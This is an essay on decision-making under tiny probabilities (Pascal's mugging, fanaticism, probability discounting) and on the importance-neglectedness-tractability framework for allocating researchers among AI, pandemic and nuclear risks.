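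The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can produce any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and would keep any promise, however generous, at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which at those odds have an expected value of 100 days. Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

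The mugger wins by getting Pascal to name a probability first and then choosing a reward large enough to outweigh it. Pascal could have escaped by replying, as he did with the money, that larger promises are less credible in proportion to their size. But he would need a reason to think that credibility always falls fast enough, and a very large reward is not always made up. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks only for a pint of beer and relies on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action affects it.

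### A chain of good deals

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that giving up the rule of expected value doesn't remove the difficulty, even if following it was Pascal's mistake. In their example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. You accept, and he offers a hundred years with a probability of 0.999 × 0.999. Each further deal multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

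| Deals accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10<sup>100</sup> | about 90% |
| 1,000 | 10<sup>1,000</sup> | about 37% |
| 10,000 | 10<sup>10,000</sup> | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10<sup>50,000</sup> | less than 1 in 10<sup>21</sup> |

Each deal looks better than the one before, but anyone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such gambles must have one of three unattractive features:

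- A reckless theory prefers an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough gain to any sure good, and so recommends the final ticket over the first.
- A timid theory sometimes permits you to turn down any gain, however large, to avoid a tiny drop in its probability, and so lets you refuse one of the deals.
- A non-transitive theory can rank every deal above the one before it without ranking the last above the first.

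Beckstead and Thomas mostly set non-transitive theories aside. Recklessness is nearly what other philosophers call fanaticism. Many people would choose timidity, since refusing one of the devil's later deals sounds like common sense. One way to be timid is to put a ceiling on value, so that after enough happy years, further ones add almost nothing.

Timidity is harder to accept when other people's lives are at stake. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle with a 10% chance of triggering a mechanism that saves 1,000 people. Suppose the mechanism could be modified so that, when triggered, it saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people the other 1%. This is clearly an improvement. A second modification raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such steps, the mechanism saves 10<sup>1,003</sup> people with a probability of 9.9%, and nobody otherwise. Someone who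 thinks that no number of lives could make up for the drop from 10% to 9.9% must refuse one of the steps, even though each step nearly always saves ten times as many people and at worst saves one fewer.

A ceiling on value has another result that seems absurd. If a great many good things had already happened in remote galaxies, the universe might be close to the ceiling, and greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would be almost worthless. This doesn't show that recklessness is right, and Beckstead and Thomas think its consequences are troubling too.

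### The defence of fanaticism

Hayden Wilkinson accepts fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) describes a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund speculative physics research. The research has a minute chance, perhaps 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>, of making possible an infinite number of blissful lives in the far future. Funding it has the higher expected value. Most people find that choice absurd, and Wilkinson shares the intuition but doesn't trust it.

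Psychologists have found that people neglect small probabilities they ought to take seriously. In one experiment, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings are good evidence against ignoring a 1% risk from AI. They are weaker evidence against ignoring a probability of 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>, which is 98 orders of magnitude smaller and could be reasonable to ignore even if 1% is not.

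Wilkinson's stronger arguments start from the idea that events nobody can affect shouldn't change what someone ought to do. Kosonen gives a simple version in *Expected Value Fanaticism*. To illustrate it with small numbers, suppose you can either create one happy life for certain or take a gamble with a 24% chance of creating five. A single draw from 100 tickets decides both the gamble and how many happy lives there are on a distant planet that you can't influence.

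| Ticket drawn | Lives from the sure option | Lives from the gamble | Lives on the distant planet | Total with the sure option | Total with the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–24 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 25–43 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 44–62 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 63–81 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 82–100 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Both choices give a 19% chance each of totals of two, three and four lives. The sure option also gives a 24% chance of a total of one and a 19% chance of five, and the gamble swaps these two chances. The gamble therefore gives the universe as a whole better prospects. If the distant planet is irrelevant to your choice, the gamble must also be better on its own. By the same reasoning, with a longer table, a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000,001 lives is better than one life for certain, and so is any smaller chance if the prize is large enough. The argument does not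 assume the rule of expected value.

Kosonen also explains a serious problem with it. When gambles can have infinitely many outcomes, the principle that distant events are irrelevant conflicts with the principle used to compare the totals. In the St. Petersburg game, someone flips a coin until it lands heads and creates 2 lives if this takes one flip, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. A worse version creates one life fewer every time. Playing the better version both here and on the distant planet ought to beat playing the worse version in both places. But the coin flips can be linked so that both pairs of games give exactly the same probabilities of the same totals. A fanatic can keep the principle about distant events for finite cases only, but then has to explain why it should hold there if it fails in general.

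A more important objection for someone dividing a research budget is that fanaticism doesn't favor work on AI in particular. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite payoff above every guaranteed finite one. A fanatical foundation would therefore have reason to abandon AI safety for Wilkinson's speculative physics, or for whatever else seemed to have the best chance of producing infinite value. If AI safety itself had some chance of producing infinite value, the foundation would have to compare infinitesimal differences between probabilities it knows nothing about.

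### Ignoring very small chances

The obvious alternative is to treat very small probabilities as zero, which philosophers call "Nicolausian discounting" after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends it by arguing that anyone who always follows expected value can end up, with high probability, poor and close to death for no good reason. Part of Monton's argument is that we live only once. The usual case for expected value relies on gains and losses averaging out in the long run, and nobody lives long enough for that to happen with a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance.

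Wilkinson replies that this is more convincing for decisions about one's own life than for moral ones. How well the world goes depends on the decisions of a vast number of people, so if they all followed expected value, even very long shots would eventually succeed. This is a good reply for chances of one in a million, which a large population can take a million times. It is less convincing for a chance of 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>, unless the universe contains an unimaginable number of people making similar decisions.

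Nicholas Smith, another defender of discounting, argues that any reasonable rule must tolerate small errors, because people have limited time and computing power and can't give an exact probability to every possible outcome. Since everyone agrees that it is fine to ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, he reasons, it should also be fine to ignore those within some small margin of zero. Wilkinson objects that the rule about the margin would need a margin of its own. If people may ignore probabilities below one in a billion, applying the same tolerance to that threshold lets them ignore those below two in a billion, then three in a billion, and eventually everything. Smith could answer that the tolerance applies only once, but this looks arbitrary.

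The most damaging objection to ignoring tiny probabilities is that an outcome's probability depends on how finely someone describes it. Beckstead and Thomas consider a 50% chance of ten happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each very improbable, so someone who ignores every tiny probability could treat the offer as worthless. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, "tail discounting", which ranks outcomes from worst to best and gives almost no weight to the extremes at either end. The ten happy years then count however finely someone divides them. But according to Cibinel (2023), any precise procedure of this kind leads either to verdicts as fanatical as those it was supposed to avoid or to circular preferences.

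Schwitzgebel (2024) argues in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* that formal decision theory breaks down when values are huge, and that people can then manage without it, as they have for most of history. This may well be the right attitude to the devil's 50,000th deal, but it would be less useful to a funder who can't tell whether the theory still works for a particular proposal.

### Whether work on AI is a case of this kind

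Price argues that Pascal's mugging isn't relevant to AI because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are very far from tiny. The essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* similarly argues that 1% isn't tiny, since roughly that share of people have coeliac disease or red hair. People reason about chances of that size all the time.

But the chance of disaster is different from the chance of preventing it. Thornley (2026) makes this point in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* with a story about a stranger who offers to fix God's coin.

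Suppose that 1,000 researchers working for their whole careers would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9%. On average, each would lower the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point, which is a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, the expected value of one career is 80,000 lives. The table repeats the calculation for smaller risks, assuming the researchers still remove a tenth of the risk.

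| Risk of catastrophe without the research | Average chance that one career averts it | Expected lives saved per career |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 trillion | 0.0008 |

These figures count only people alive today. For a researcher who could save 100 lives in medicine, work on AI does more good as long as the risk is above 1 in 8,000. If the risk is one in a billion, the case for AI work holds only if the loss includes an enormous number of future people, and the argument then starts to resemble Pascal's mugging. The philosophical dispute about fanaticism therefore matters most to people who think the risk is minute. At the probabilities that most forecasters give, whether the researchers would remove a tenth of the risk matters much more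 than that dispute.

Someone might still hesitate to spend a career on a 1 in 100,000 chance of making the difference. The forum post *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* replies that people routinely prevent, reduce or insure against risks of one in a million. It also cites an estimate which implies that, in an election with 10 million voters, the chance of casting the decisive vote is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million, depending on how close the election is. The researcher's chance is at least ten times higher, and people don't generally think that voters are being swindled. However, people also vote to support democracy or to express a view, and they might still vote if they knew that their vote would not be decisive, so their behaviour is only weak evidence that they accept such odds.

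Seat belts don't have this problem, because people wear them mainly to avoid injury. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have used seat belts and helmets to argue that acting on very small chances isn't fanatical. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees about belts and helmets, but denies that they justify arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large benefit. The sacrifices are very different, since putting on a belt takes two seconds and a research career takes forty years. A driver also repeats the choice. If a belt had a one-in-a-million chance of saving your life on each trip, it would have about a 5% chance over 50,000 trips, so it is easy to see why someone would make a habit of wearing it. A researcher has only one career, and can get a similarly reassuring figure only by considering the one percentage point that the whole group of 1,000 contributes.

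It is reasonable to assess the efforts as a group, because assessing each one alone gives odd results. A career lasts about 80,000 hours, so in this example an hour of research has, on average, about a 1 in 8 billion chance of averting the catastrophe. A foundation that ignored all chances below one in a billion would pay for the whole career but refuse to pay for any single hour. Kosonen's asteroid defences have the same structure, since each is almost useless alone but all of them together are nearly certain to work.

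The group's average can also hide differences within it. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 researchers work on projects that together lower the risk by two percentage points, while the other 400 work on projects that raise it by one. The net reduction is still one point, and the average researcher's chance of averting the catastrophe is still 1 in 100,000. But someone in the larger group has a 1 in 30,000 chance of averting it, and someone in the smaller group has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing it. A researcher who can't tell the two kinds of project apart would more than triple the expected value of their career by learning to do so, a far larger gain than they would get from learning that the risk of catastrophe was 12% rather than 10%.

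## Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Nobody can directly measure how much one more researcher would lower the risk from AI, so funders and career advisers usually break the question into parts. The best-known method scores a problem on its importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is how much good would come from solving the whole problem. Neglectedness is how few resources it receives, and tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve.

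The method comes from GiveWell Labs, a project that searched for promising causes for large donors and later became Open Philanthropy. In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2013) planned to spend about 20 hours on each of many causes, asking what the problem was, what anyone could do about it and who else was working on it. The aim was to find causes that received unusually little philanthropic money and attention for their importance and tractability. A year later, in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, Karnofsky listed importance, tractability and "crowdedness" as separate criteria, but stressed that his team could judge them only roughly. The team thought it could tell enormously important policy areas from reasonably important and relatively unimportant ones, but had limited confidence even in that.

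Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the criteria formal definitions in late 2014, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's page on the *ITN framework*. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* explains this version, which turns each criterion into a ratio:

- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
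- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra worker

Multiplying the three ratios cancels out "percentage of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources", leaving the good done per extra worker, which is the marginal value of joining. For example, if 200 people work on a problem that kills 1 million people, solving 1% of it saves 10,000 lives, and one extra worker is a 0.5% increase in workers. If a 1% increase in workers would solve 0.1% of the problem, its tractability is 0.1, and the next worker saves 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 500 lives.

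Because the terms cancel, tractability multiplied by neglectedness is the share of the problem that one extra worker solves, so anyone who can estimate that share directly doesn't need to count the existing workers. Largely for this reason, levin, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, would drop neglectedness and instead look at the existing projects and ask whether a newcomer could improve on them. That is good advice for someone who knows a field well. 80,000 Hours agrees that direct estimates are sensible where the data exist, as they often do in health, but says they are extremely hard to make for political advocacy and original research. Most work on AI risk is one or the other. It is easier to count the people in a field and guess what twice as many would achieve than to guess what one of them achieves.

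80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two extra points mean a tenfold difference, then adds the scores. The results are still very rough, and 80,000 Hours treats a gap of three points or less as a close call, even though three points mean a difference of about thirtyfold.

### Why the next worker usually achieves less

Neglect matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first. In the 2000s, expanding childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa would have saved a life for about $300 in today's money, according to 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*. Large organisations have since taken most of those opportunities, and the cheapest programmes still open to donors cost about $3,000 per life saved.

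In research, nobody has a price list. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), by Cotton-Barratt, deals with questions such as how to build an economical fusion reactor, where people don't know how much work the answer will take even to the nearest factor of ten. The argument runs as follows:

1. A problem has some difficulty *D*. Researchers have the whole solution once their total effort reaches *D*, and nothing before then.
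2. Nobody knows *D*. Someone who is very unsure of it should spread their belief over several orders of magnitude, without giving any one of them a large share.
3. As an approximation, they can spread it evenly between the lowest plausible difficulty, *x*, and the highest, *y*, so that each tenfold range is equally likely to contain *D*.
4. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches *z* is then ln(*z*/*x*) ÷ ln(*y*/*x*), where ln is the natural logarithm. Every doubling of effort adds the same chance of success.
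5. The chance that one more unit of effort brings success is the slope of that curve, 1 ÷ (*z* × ln(*y*/*x*)), which is inversely proportional to the effort so far.

If a problem might take anywhere from 100 to 1 million researcher-years to solve, each of the four tenfold ranges has a 25% chance of containing the amount needed. Doubling the work from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success, and so does doubling it from 100,000 to 200,000, which takes a hundred times as much extra work. This pattern, called logarithmic returns, is the reason for dividing by the resources already in use, *R*. If one problem has ten times the resources of another, an extra unit spent on it achieves about a tenth as much.

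The rule needs a small correction once work has begun, because failure rules out the easier possibilities and so makes each of the remaining ones more probable. After 1,000 researcher-years without a solution, the next researcher-year has about a 1 in 6,900 chance of success. After 10,000, the chance is about 1 in 46,000. Ten times the effort has therefore made the next researcher-year 6.7 times less likely to succeed, rather than ten times.

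Cotton-Barratt gives a separate argument for research fields in a companion piece, because a field contains many problems. A field might have ten problems that take about one researcher-year each, ten that take about ten each and ten that take about a hundred each. If people start with the easiest, the first ten solutions take about 10 researcher-years, the next ten take 100 and the last ten take 1,000. Each batch takes ten times as much work as the one before, so returns are again roughly logarithmic. People usually can't tell in advance which problems are easy, but this changes the result less than one might expect. In one of Cotton-Barratt's simulations, with 100 equally valuable problems and effort spread evenly over all the unsolved ones, work was about a quarter as productive after 1,000 units of effort as after 200, compared with a fifth if returns were exactly logarithmic.

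In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt collects suggestive real-world evidence for logarithmic returns. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that science had produced first-rate discoveries at a steady pace while its resources grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. American drug approvals show a similar pattern. In manufacturing, each doubling of production tends to cut costs by a fixed percentage, although this fits the theory only with extra assumptions about how firms learn. The evidence supports diminishing returns more strongly than it supports a specifically logarithmic curve. Rescher's result depends on which discoveries count as first-rate, and Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that drug approvals may have slowed partly for other reasons.

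One finding suggests that returns diminish more slowly in young fields. Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with its total number of contributors. The number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. If progress follows the same pattern, a tenfold increase in workers makes the next one about a third as useful in a new field, compared with a tenth in a mature one. Counting good contributors is a crude measure of progress, but the difference could matter a great deal for a field as young as AI safety.

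### Telling importance from neglect

A problem can be important without being neglected or needing more people, though people often treat importance as if it implied both. This table illustrates the point with invented numbers for equally tractable problems. The last column divides each problem's scale by the number of people working on it.

| Problem | Scale | People working on it | Value of one more worker |
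|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| B | 5 | 100 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 |

A is twenty times as important as B, but an additional worker does five times as much good in B as in A. C is the most neglected of the three, but it is so small that it is no better a choice than A. If A's workforce stays the same, B's advantage over A will disappear once B has 500 workers. These comparisons don't mean that A gets too much attention in absolute terms or that its 10,000 workers are wasting their time, and it would be a disaster if they all left for B.

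The value of additional work on a risk can fall even as the estimated risk rises. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is estimated at 2% and 100 people are working to prevent it. Later, better evidence raises the estimate to 10%, which attracts more people and brings the total to 1,000. The problem is now five times as important, but ten times as many people are working on it, so with logarithmic returns the next worker does only half as much good as before. Someone might therefore leave the field for a more neglected risk even though they think AI is more dangerous than they used to.

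The conclusion reverses under the square-root curve for young fields. Ten times as many workers would cut the value of the next worker by a factor of only 3.2, while importance rose by a factor of five, so the next worker would do about 1.6 times as much good as before. Whether growing concern about AI has made the field a better or worse choice for a newcomer therefore depends partly on how quickly returns diminish, which nobody has measured for this field.

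Neglect can also make up for a low probability, but only up to a point. If two catastrophes would be equally bad and equally tractable, one more worker does as much expected good on a 0.1% risk with ten people working on it as on a 10% risk with 1,000. On a one-in-a-million risk with ten people, that worker would do a thousand times less. Few problems are much more neglected than this, because even obscure ones usually attract somebody. Unless a thorough search shows otherwise, 80,000 Hours assumes that a problem already receives at least $1 million a year, which it scores the same as ten full-time staff. The case for working on a one-in-a-million scenario therefore has to rest on a much larger loss or on unusually effective work.

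The calculation is easy to distort by defining the problem broadly when estimating its importance and narrowly when counting the people working on it. If 1,000 people work on AI risk and 20 of them study one technique, an advocate might divide the whole danger by 20, which makes the next worker look fifty times too valuable. Those 20 are working only on the part of the danger that their technique could remove. 80,000 Hours also warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to score better than a broad one. For example, malaria looks more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of global health. Comparing "AI" with "rogue AI agents that copy themselves" would be biased in the same way.

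### Why a problem is neglected

Neglect is a reason to work on a problem only if other people have bad reasons for neglecting it. Ageing, for example, causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health in some way, and 80,000 Hours counts only a tiny number of institutes that try to prevent its underlying causes. But many scientists stay away because they believe the problem is very hard. In a case like this, the small number of researchers is partly a sign of low tractability.

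A problem can also be neglected because it isn't real. If the people who know a subject best have looked into a danger and found nothing, their choice not to work on it is evidence that the danger is small. The AI researchers on the 2009 panel thought the radical scenarios were unlikely, so the neglect of those scenarios in the 2010s was some evidence against them. That evidence was fairly weak, because most researchers hadn't looked into the scenarios, and few had even by the time of the 2023 survey.

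Neglect is the strongest evidence that a problem is a good choice when other funders have different aims from yours. If they had the same aims and chose well, they would already have moved their money to wherever it did most good, and a neglected problem would be no better a choice than a crowded one. 80,000 Hours argues that someone who cares about a group ten times as much as the average person does should expect to find opportunities that are ten times as good by their own standards, and gives future generations as its main example. Different aims explain why few people would pay to improve the world of the year 3000, but they are a weaker explanation for the neglect of a disaster that might kill people now alive, since nearly everyone already cares about that. It is more likely that people doubt the danger or hope somebody else will pay.

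#### Fields that are just starting

Dividing by the number of workers gives enormous scores to problems that almost nobody works on. In *A cause can be too neglected*, the forum user saulius recalls seeing it as an advantage that seemingly nobody was working on the welfare of baitfish or of rodents fed to pet snakes. But saulius now also sees a disadvantage, because the first people in a new field have to do set-up work, starting with learning a subject that no expert can teach them.

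Some projects achieve almost nothing below a certain size. One reader of a forum post on tractability gave the example of COVID-19 vaccines. When the disease appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but raising the total from $1 million to $2 million would have had almost no chance of solving the problem, since neither sum could pay for distribution to billions of people. Raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have had a real chance. The same reader called logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior". This is a starting assumption for people who know nothing about the structure of a problem, and those who know something about it should use that knowledge instead.

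Early work can still be valuable if it makes later work possible or shows that a problem is easier than it looked. 80,000 Hours expects diminishing returns in broad areas but accepts that returns may increase until about 100 people work on an issue. If so, a field of five people may be no better a choice than a field of fifty, although the formula makes it look ten times better.

#### Gaps in crowded fields

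Some approaches to a problem can be neglected even when the problem as a whole gets a lot of attention. Governments have worked for decades to prevent nuclear war, but very few people study how to feed the survivors if smoke blocked out the sun. Karnofsky noticed the same unevenness in American policy, where an issue might attract a lot of academic research but hardly any work from think tanks. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, says it considers several kinds of activity within each cause and looks for "major gaps".

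For a researcher choosing a project, how neglected each topic is may matter more than how neglected the whole field is. Suppose 1,000 people work on AI risk, of whom 900 pursue similar technical ideas and ten study how governments could verify a treaty. The total is of little use to a treaty specialist. But the other 990 may have avoided treaty verification because they think it won't work, and the ten can take credit only for the part of the risk that verification could remove.

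#### Help that will arrive anyway

The number of people working on a problem today can be a poor guide to how much work it will have received by the time it matters. If 100 people work on a danger that is ten years away and their number never changes, they will have put in 1,000 worker-years by the deadline. If their number doubles every year, the total will be about 102,000. If returns are logarithmic in total worker-years, an extra worker-year is worth about a hundred times less in the growing field, even though the two fields look equally neglected today.

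There is some reason to expect such growth for any catastrophe that people come to believe in, because they are willing to pay a lot for their own safety. American agencies value each expected life saved at about $10 million when they judge safety rules. At that rate, a reduction of just a tenth of a percentage point in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all Americans would be worth more than $3 trillion to them. Nobody expects the country to spend that much, and officials designed the $10 million figure for far smaller decisions. But if even a small part of this latent demand turned into spending, AI risk would no longer be neglected. There is much less latent demand for work that benefits only people in the distant future.

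Future workers also have to arrive in time to help. If the danger is two years away, the doubling field has only 300 worker-years before the deadline, against 200 for the static one, so today's headcount is a good guide to how much work will be done. Someone who accepts the forecasts of November 2026 should therefore give more weight to present neglect than someone who expects transformative AI in the 2050s. Early workers may also change how much help comes later, by attracting others or by leaving them less to do. Cotton-Barratt assumes for simplicity that they do neither, and says the assumption could fail in either direction.

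### How much tractability can vary

The scoring tables at 80,000 Hours allow for differences between problems of 100 million times in scale and a million times in neglectedness. Tractability is harder to estimate than either, but Kwa (2022) argues in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* that it varies less, provided that returns are logarithmic.

Kwa starts with a problem where doubling the resources would solve 10% of it in expectation. If another problem were ten times less tractable, each doubling would solve only 1%, so solving 10% would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. Kwa thinks most problems that are solvable in theory are easier than that. For example, Kwa thinks that with 1,000 times the resources, humanity would have a much better than 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars. If a problem were instead ten times more tractable than the starting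 point, one doubling would solve it completely, and opportunities that good are rare. Most problems should therefore be within a factor of ten of the starting point in either direction, a hundredfold range in all.

Cotton-Barratt reaches a similar conclusion from a formula for the value of research. The expected benefit of an extra dollar is roughly *pB* ÷ (*R* × ln(*y*/*z*)), where *B* is the yearly benefit of having a solution, *R* is yearly spending, and *p* is the chance of success by the time total spending has grown from its present level, *z*, to *y*. For fusion, Cotton-Barratt guesses at a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, spending of $5 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its present level. Each extra dollar is then worth about $22. If total spending had to reach 10,000 times its present level for the same chance of success, each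 extra dollar would still be worth about $11, because the formula depends only on the logarithm of the difficulty.

The fusion estimate counts the benefit of getting a solution sooner and assumes that somebody would find it eventually. That assumption doesn't carry over to a catastrophe, where a solution that arrives a year late is worthless. Because the chance of success, *p*, is outside the formula's logarithm, a problem that is almost certainly impossible, such as building a perpetual-motion machine, has almost no tractability. Cotton-Barratt adds a further factor for problems that may be solvable one day but certainly not soon, such as sending people to other stars. When Ng compared evil AI to overpopulation on Mars, he was in effect claiming that AI safety belonged in this group. If he was right at the time, the work could not have been worthwhile, however large or neglected the danger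 was.

Kwa accepts that some problems are extremely intractable because nobody has a plan of attack. The mathematician Richard Hamming said that he and his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity for this reason, although success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. One reader of Kwa's post noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has worked on AI risk for longer than almost anyone, had also come to see no promising way to attack the core problem in its field. This is a serious objection to further work of the same kind. It applies less to research on monitoring AI systems or slowing their development, which might lower the risk without solving the core problem.

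Returns are sometimes linear rather than logarithmic. When people clear rubbish from a yard, for example, each extra person removes about as much as the last. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) shows that tractability then rises in exact proportion to the work already done and cancels out the neglectedness term, so the number of people already working makes no difference to what the next one achieves. The paper suggests replacing neglectedness with "leverage", the progress that the next unit of work would make relative to the average over the whole problem. Leverage stays constant when returns are linear, and falls as people take the easy opportunities when returns diminish. Some AI safety work, such as checking a large set of AI-written programs by hand for hidden flaws, may have nearly linear returns.

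Kwa's range also leaves out work that does harm. Another reader cited Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker in AI governance, as saying that almost all the interventions he looked into were as likely to make things worse as to make them better. If the possible harms of such an intervention are about as large as the possible benefits, its expected value is near zero, however important or neglected the problem is. If an intervention does more harm than good on average, the net harm is greater when the problem is larger and more neglected, because the formula multiplies harm as it would a benefit.

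## Dividing effort among several catastrophic risks

A newcomer can choose which problem to join by comparing the value of one more worker on each. A government or large foundation also has to split a whole budget between AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers. As a simple rule for this, the economist Robin Hanson suggests dividing effort mainly by how probable each scenario is, while Toby Ord suggests dividing it by how much each risk adds to the total.

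Hanson's rule, as he explained it in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), is that effort should be "roughly proportional to probability, except with some kicker for extremity of consequences". He thinks people who are serious about the future should list the possible scenarios, divide their effort among them according to likelihood, and later shift some of it toward any that turn out to be unusually extreme. He wants the shift to be tentative because nobody knows how extreme a scenario is, or how much anyone could influence it, until they have explored it in some depth.

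He concluded that far too large a share of the people who think about the future were focused on AI risk. But he also thought human-level AI was at least a century away. Someone who applies his rule to the forecasts of November 2026 would give AI a large share.

Ord's rule for existential risks is that if they are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more tractable, the world should ideally give each one resources in proportion to its contribution to total existential risk. *A critique of The Precipice*, which four participants in a fault-finding contest wrote about one chapter of Ord's book, quotes and disputes this rule.

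The two rules agree when every scenario is equally bad, which is roughly true of existential catastrophes, but they can differ enormously when the losses differ. Suppose one scenario has a 20% chance of happening and would kill 10 million people, while another has a 2% chance and would kill 8 billion. Allocating effort by probability alone would give the first ten times as much as the second. Allocating it by expected deaths would give the second 80 times as much as the first. Hanson's allowance for extreme consequences would have to be 800-fold for the two rules to agree, and he seems to have meant a much smaller one. His caution makes sense for a scenario that nobody has studied, but it takes little study to know that extinction would be worse than a disaster that killed 10 million people.

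### Deriving the proportional rule

Ord's rule follows from logarithmic returns and a fixed budget:

1. A risk has a probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. *R* people work on it.
2. Returns are logarithmic, so the share of the risk that these people remove is *k* × ln(*R*) plus a constant, where *k* measures how tractable the risk is.
3. One more person therefore averts an expected loss of *p* × *L* × *k* ÷ *R*.
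4. The total number of people is fixed. If the next person would avert more on one risk than on another, moving somebody to the first risk increases the total loss averted.
5. In the best division, no such move helps, so *p* × *L* × *k* ÷ *R* is the same for every risk.
6. *R* is therefore proportional to *p* × *L* × *k*. If *L* and *k* are the same for every risk, *R* is proportional to *p*.

The derivation also applies when nobody knows which risk is more tractable. The loss averted is proportional to *k*, so a planner can replace each unknown *k* with its average. If the averages are equal, the planner divides effort as if the risks were equally tractable.

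*A critique of The Precipice* objects that Ord gives no argument for the rule and that its apparent source, an article by Cotton-Barratt, only conjectures it. The derivation answers this objection if returns are logarithmic. The critique's other objection, that the risks don't look equally tractable, is harder to answer. It argues that scientists understand dangerous pathogens fairly well, while nobody can say exactly how an AI disaster would unfold. If this difference makes work on AI a third as tractable as work on pandemics, and Ord's probabilities are right, the two risks should get equal numbers of people.

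The rule also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If progress grows with the square root of the workforce, as it may in young fields, each risk's share of people should be proportional to the square of its probability, so a risk that is three times as likely should get nine times as many people. If returns don't diminish at all, everyone should work on whichever risk has the largest *p* × *L* × *k*.

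### Dividing 1,000 researchers

The table shows how the proportional rule would divide 1,000 researchers under two sets of probabilities. The first set is Ord's estimates for existential catastrophes. The second comes from a cost-benefit study by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who count any event that kills at least 5 billion people as a catastrophe.

| Risk | Chance of existential catastrophe (Ord) | Researchers | Chance of catastrophe (Shulman and Thornley) | Researchers |
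|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 | 739 | 10% | 556 |
| Pandemics | 1 in 30 | 246 | 3% | 167 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 7 | 5% | 278 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 7 | not included | – |

Nuclear war gets 7 researchers in one division and 278 in the other, mostly because the two columns cover different losses. Shulman and Thornley would fully count a nuclear war that killed 5 billion people, but Ord would count it only if the survivors never recovered. A planner therefore has to decide how much worse a permanent catastrophe is than a recoverable one before the rule is useful, and more accurate forecasts of nuclear war wouldn't settle that question.

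Choosing the wrong loss to count can waste much of the research effort. With climate change left out and logarithmic returns assumed, using Ord's figures when the second set is right is equivalent to losing 54% of the researchers, because it undoes about five doublings of the work on nuclear war. The opposite mistake is equivalent to losing about 25% of them. A planner who can't decide could average the two divisions, which puts about 650 people on AI, 207 on pandemics and 143 on nuclear war. This would be equivalent to losing 6% of the workforce if the second set is right and 12% if Ord's is. The average looks like the better choice unless the planner is confident about which loss to count.

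The result also depends on the probability of an AI catastrophe. If Ord's other figures stay the same, AI's share changes as follows:

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | Researchers on AI, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 934 |
| 10% | 739 |
| 1% | 221 |
| 0.1% | 28 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.03 |

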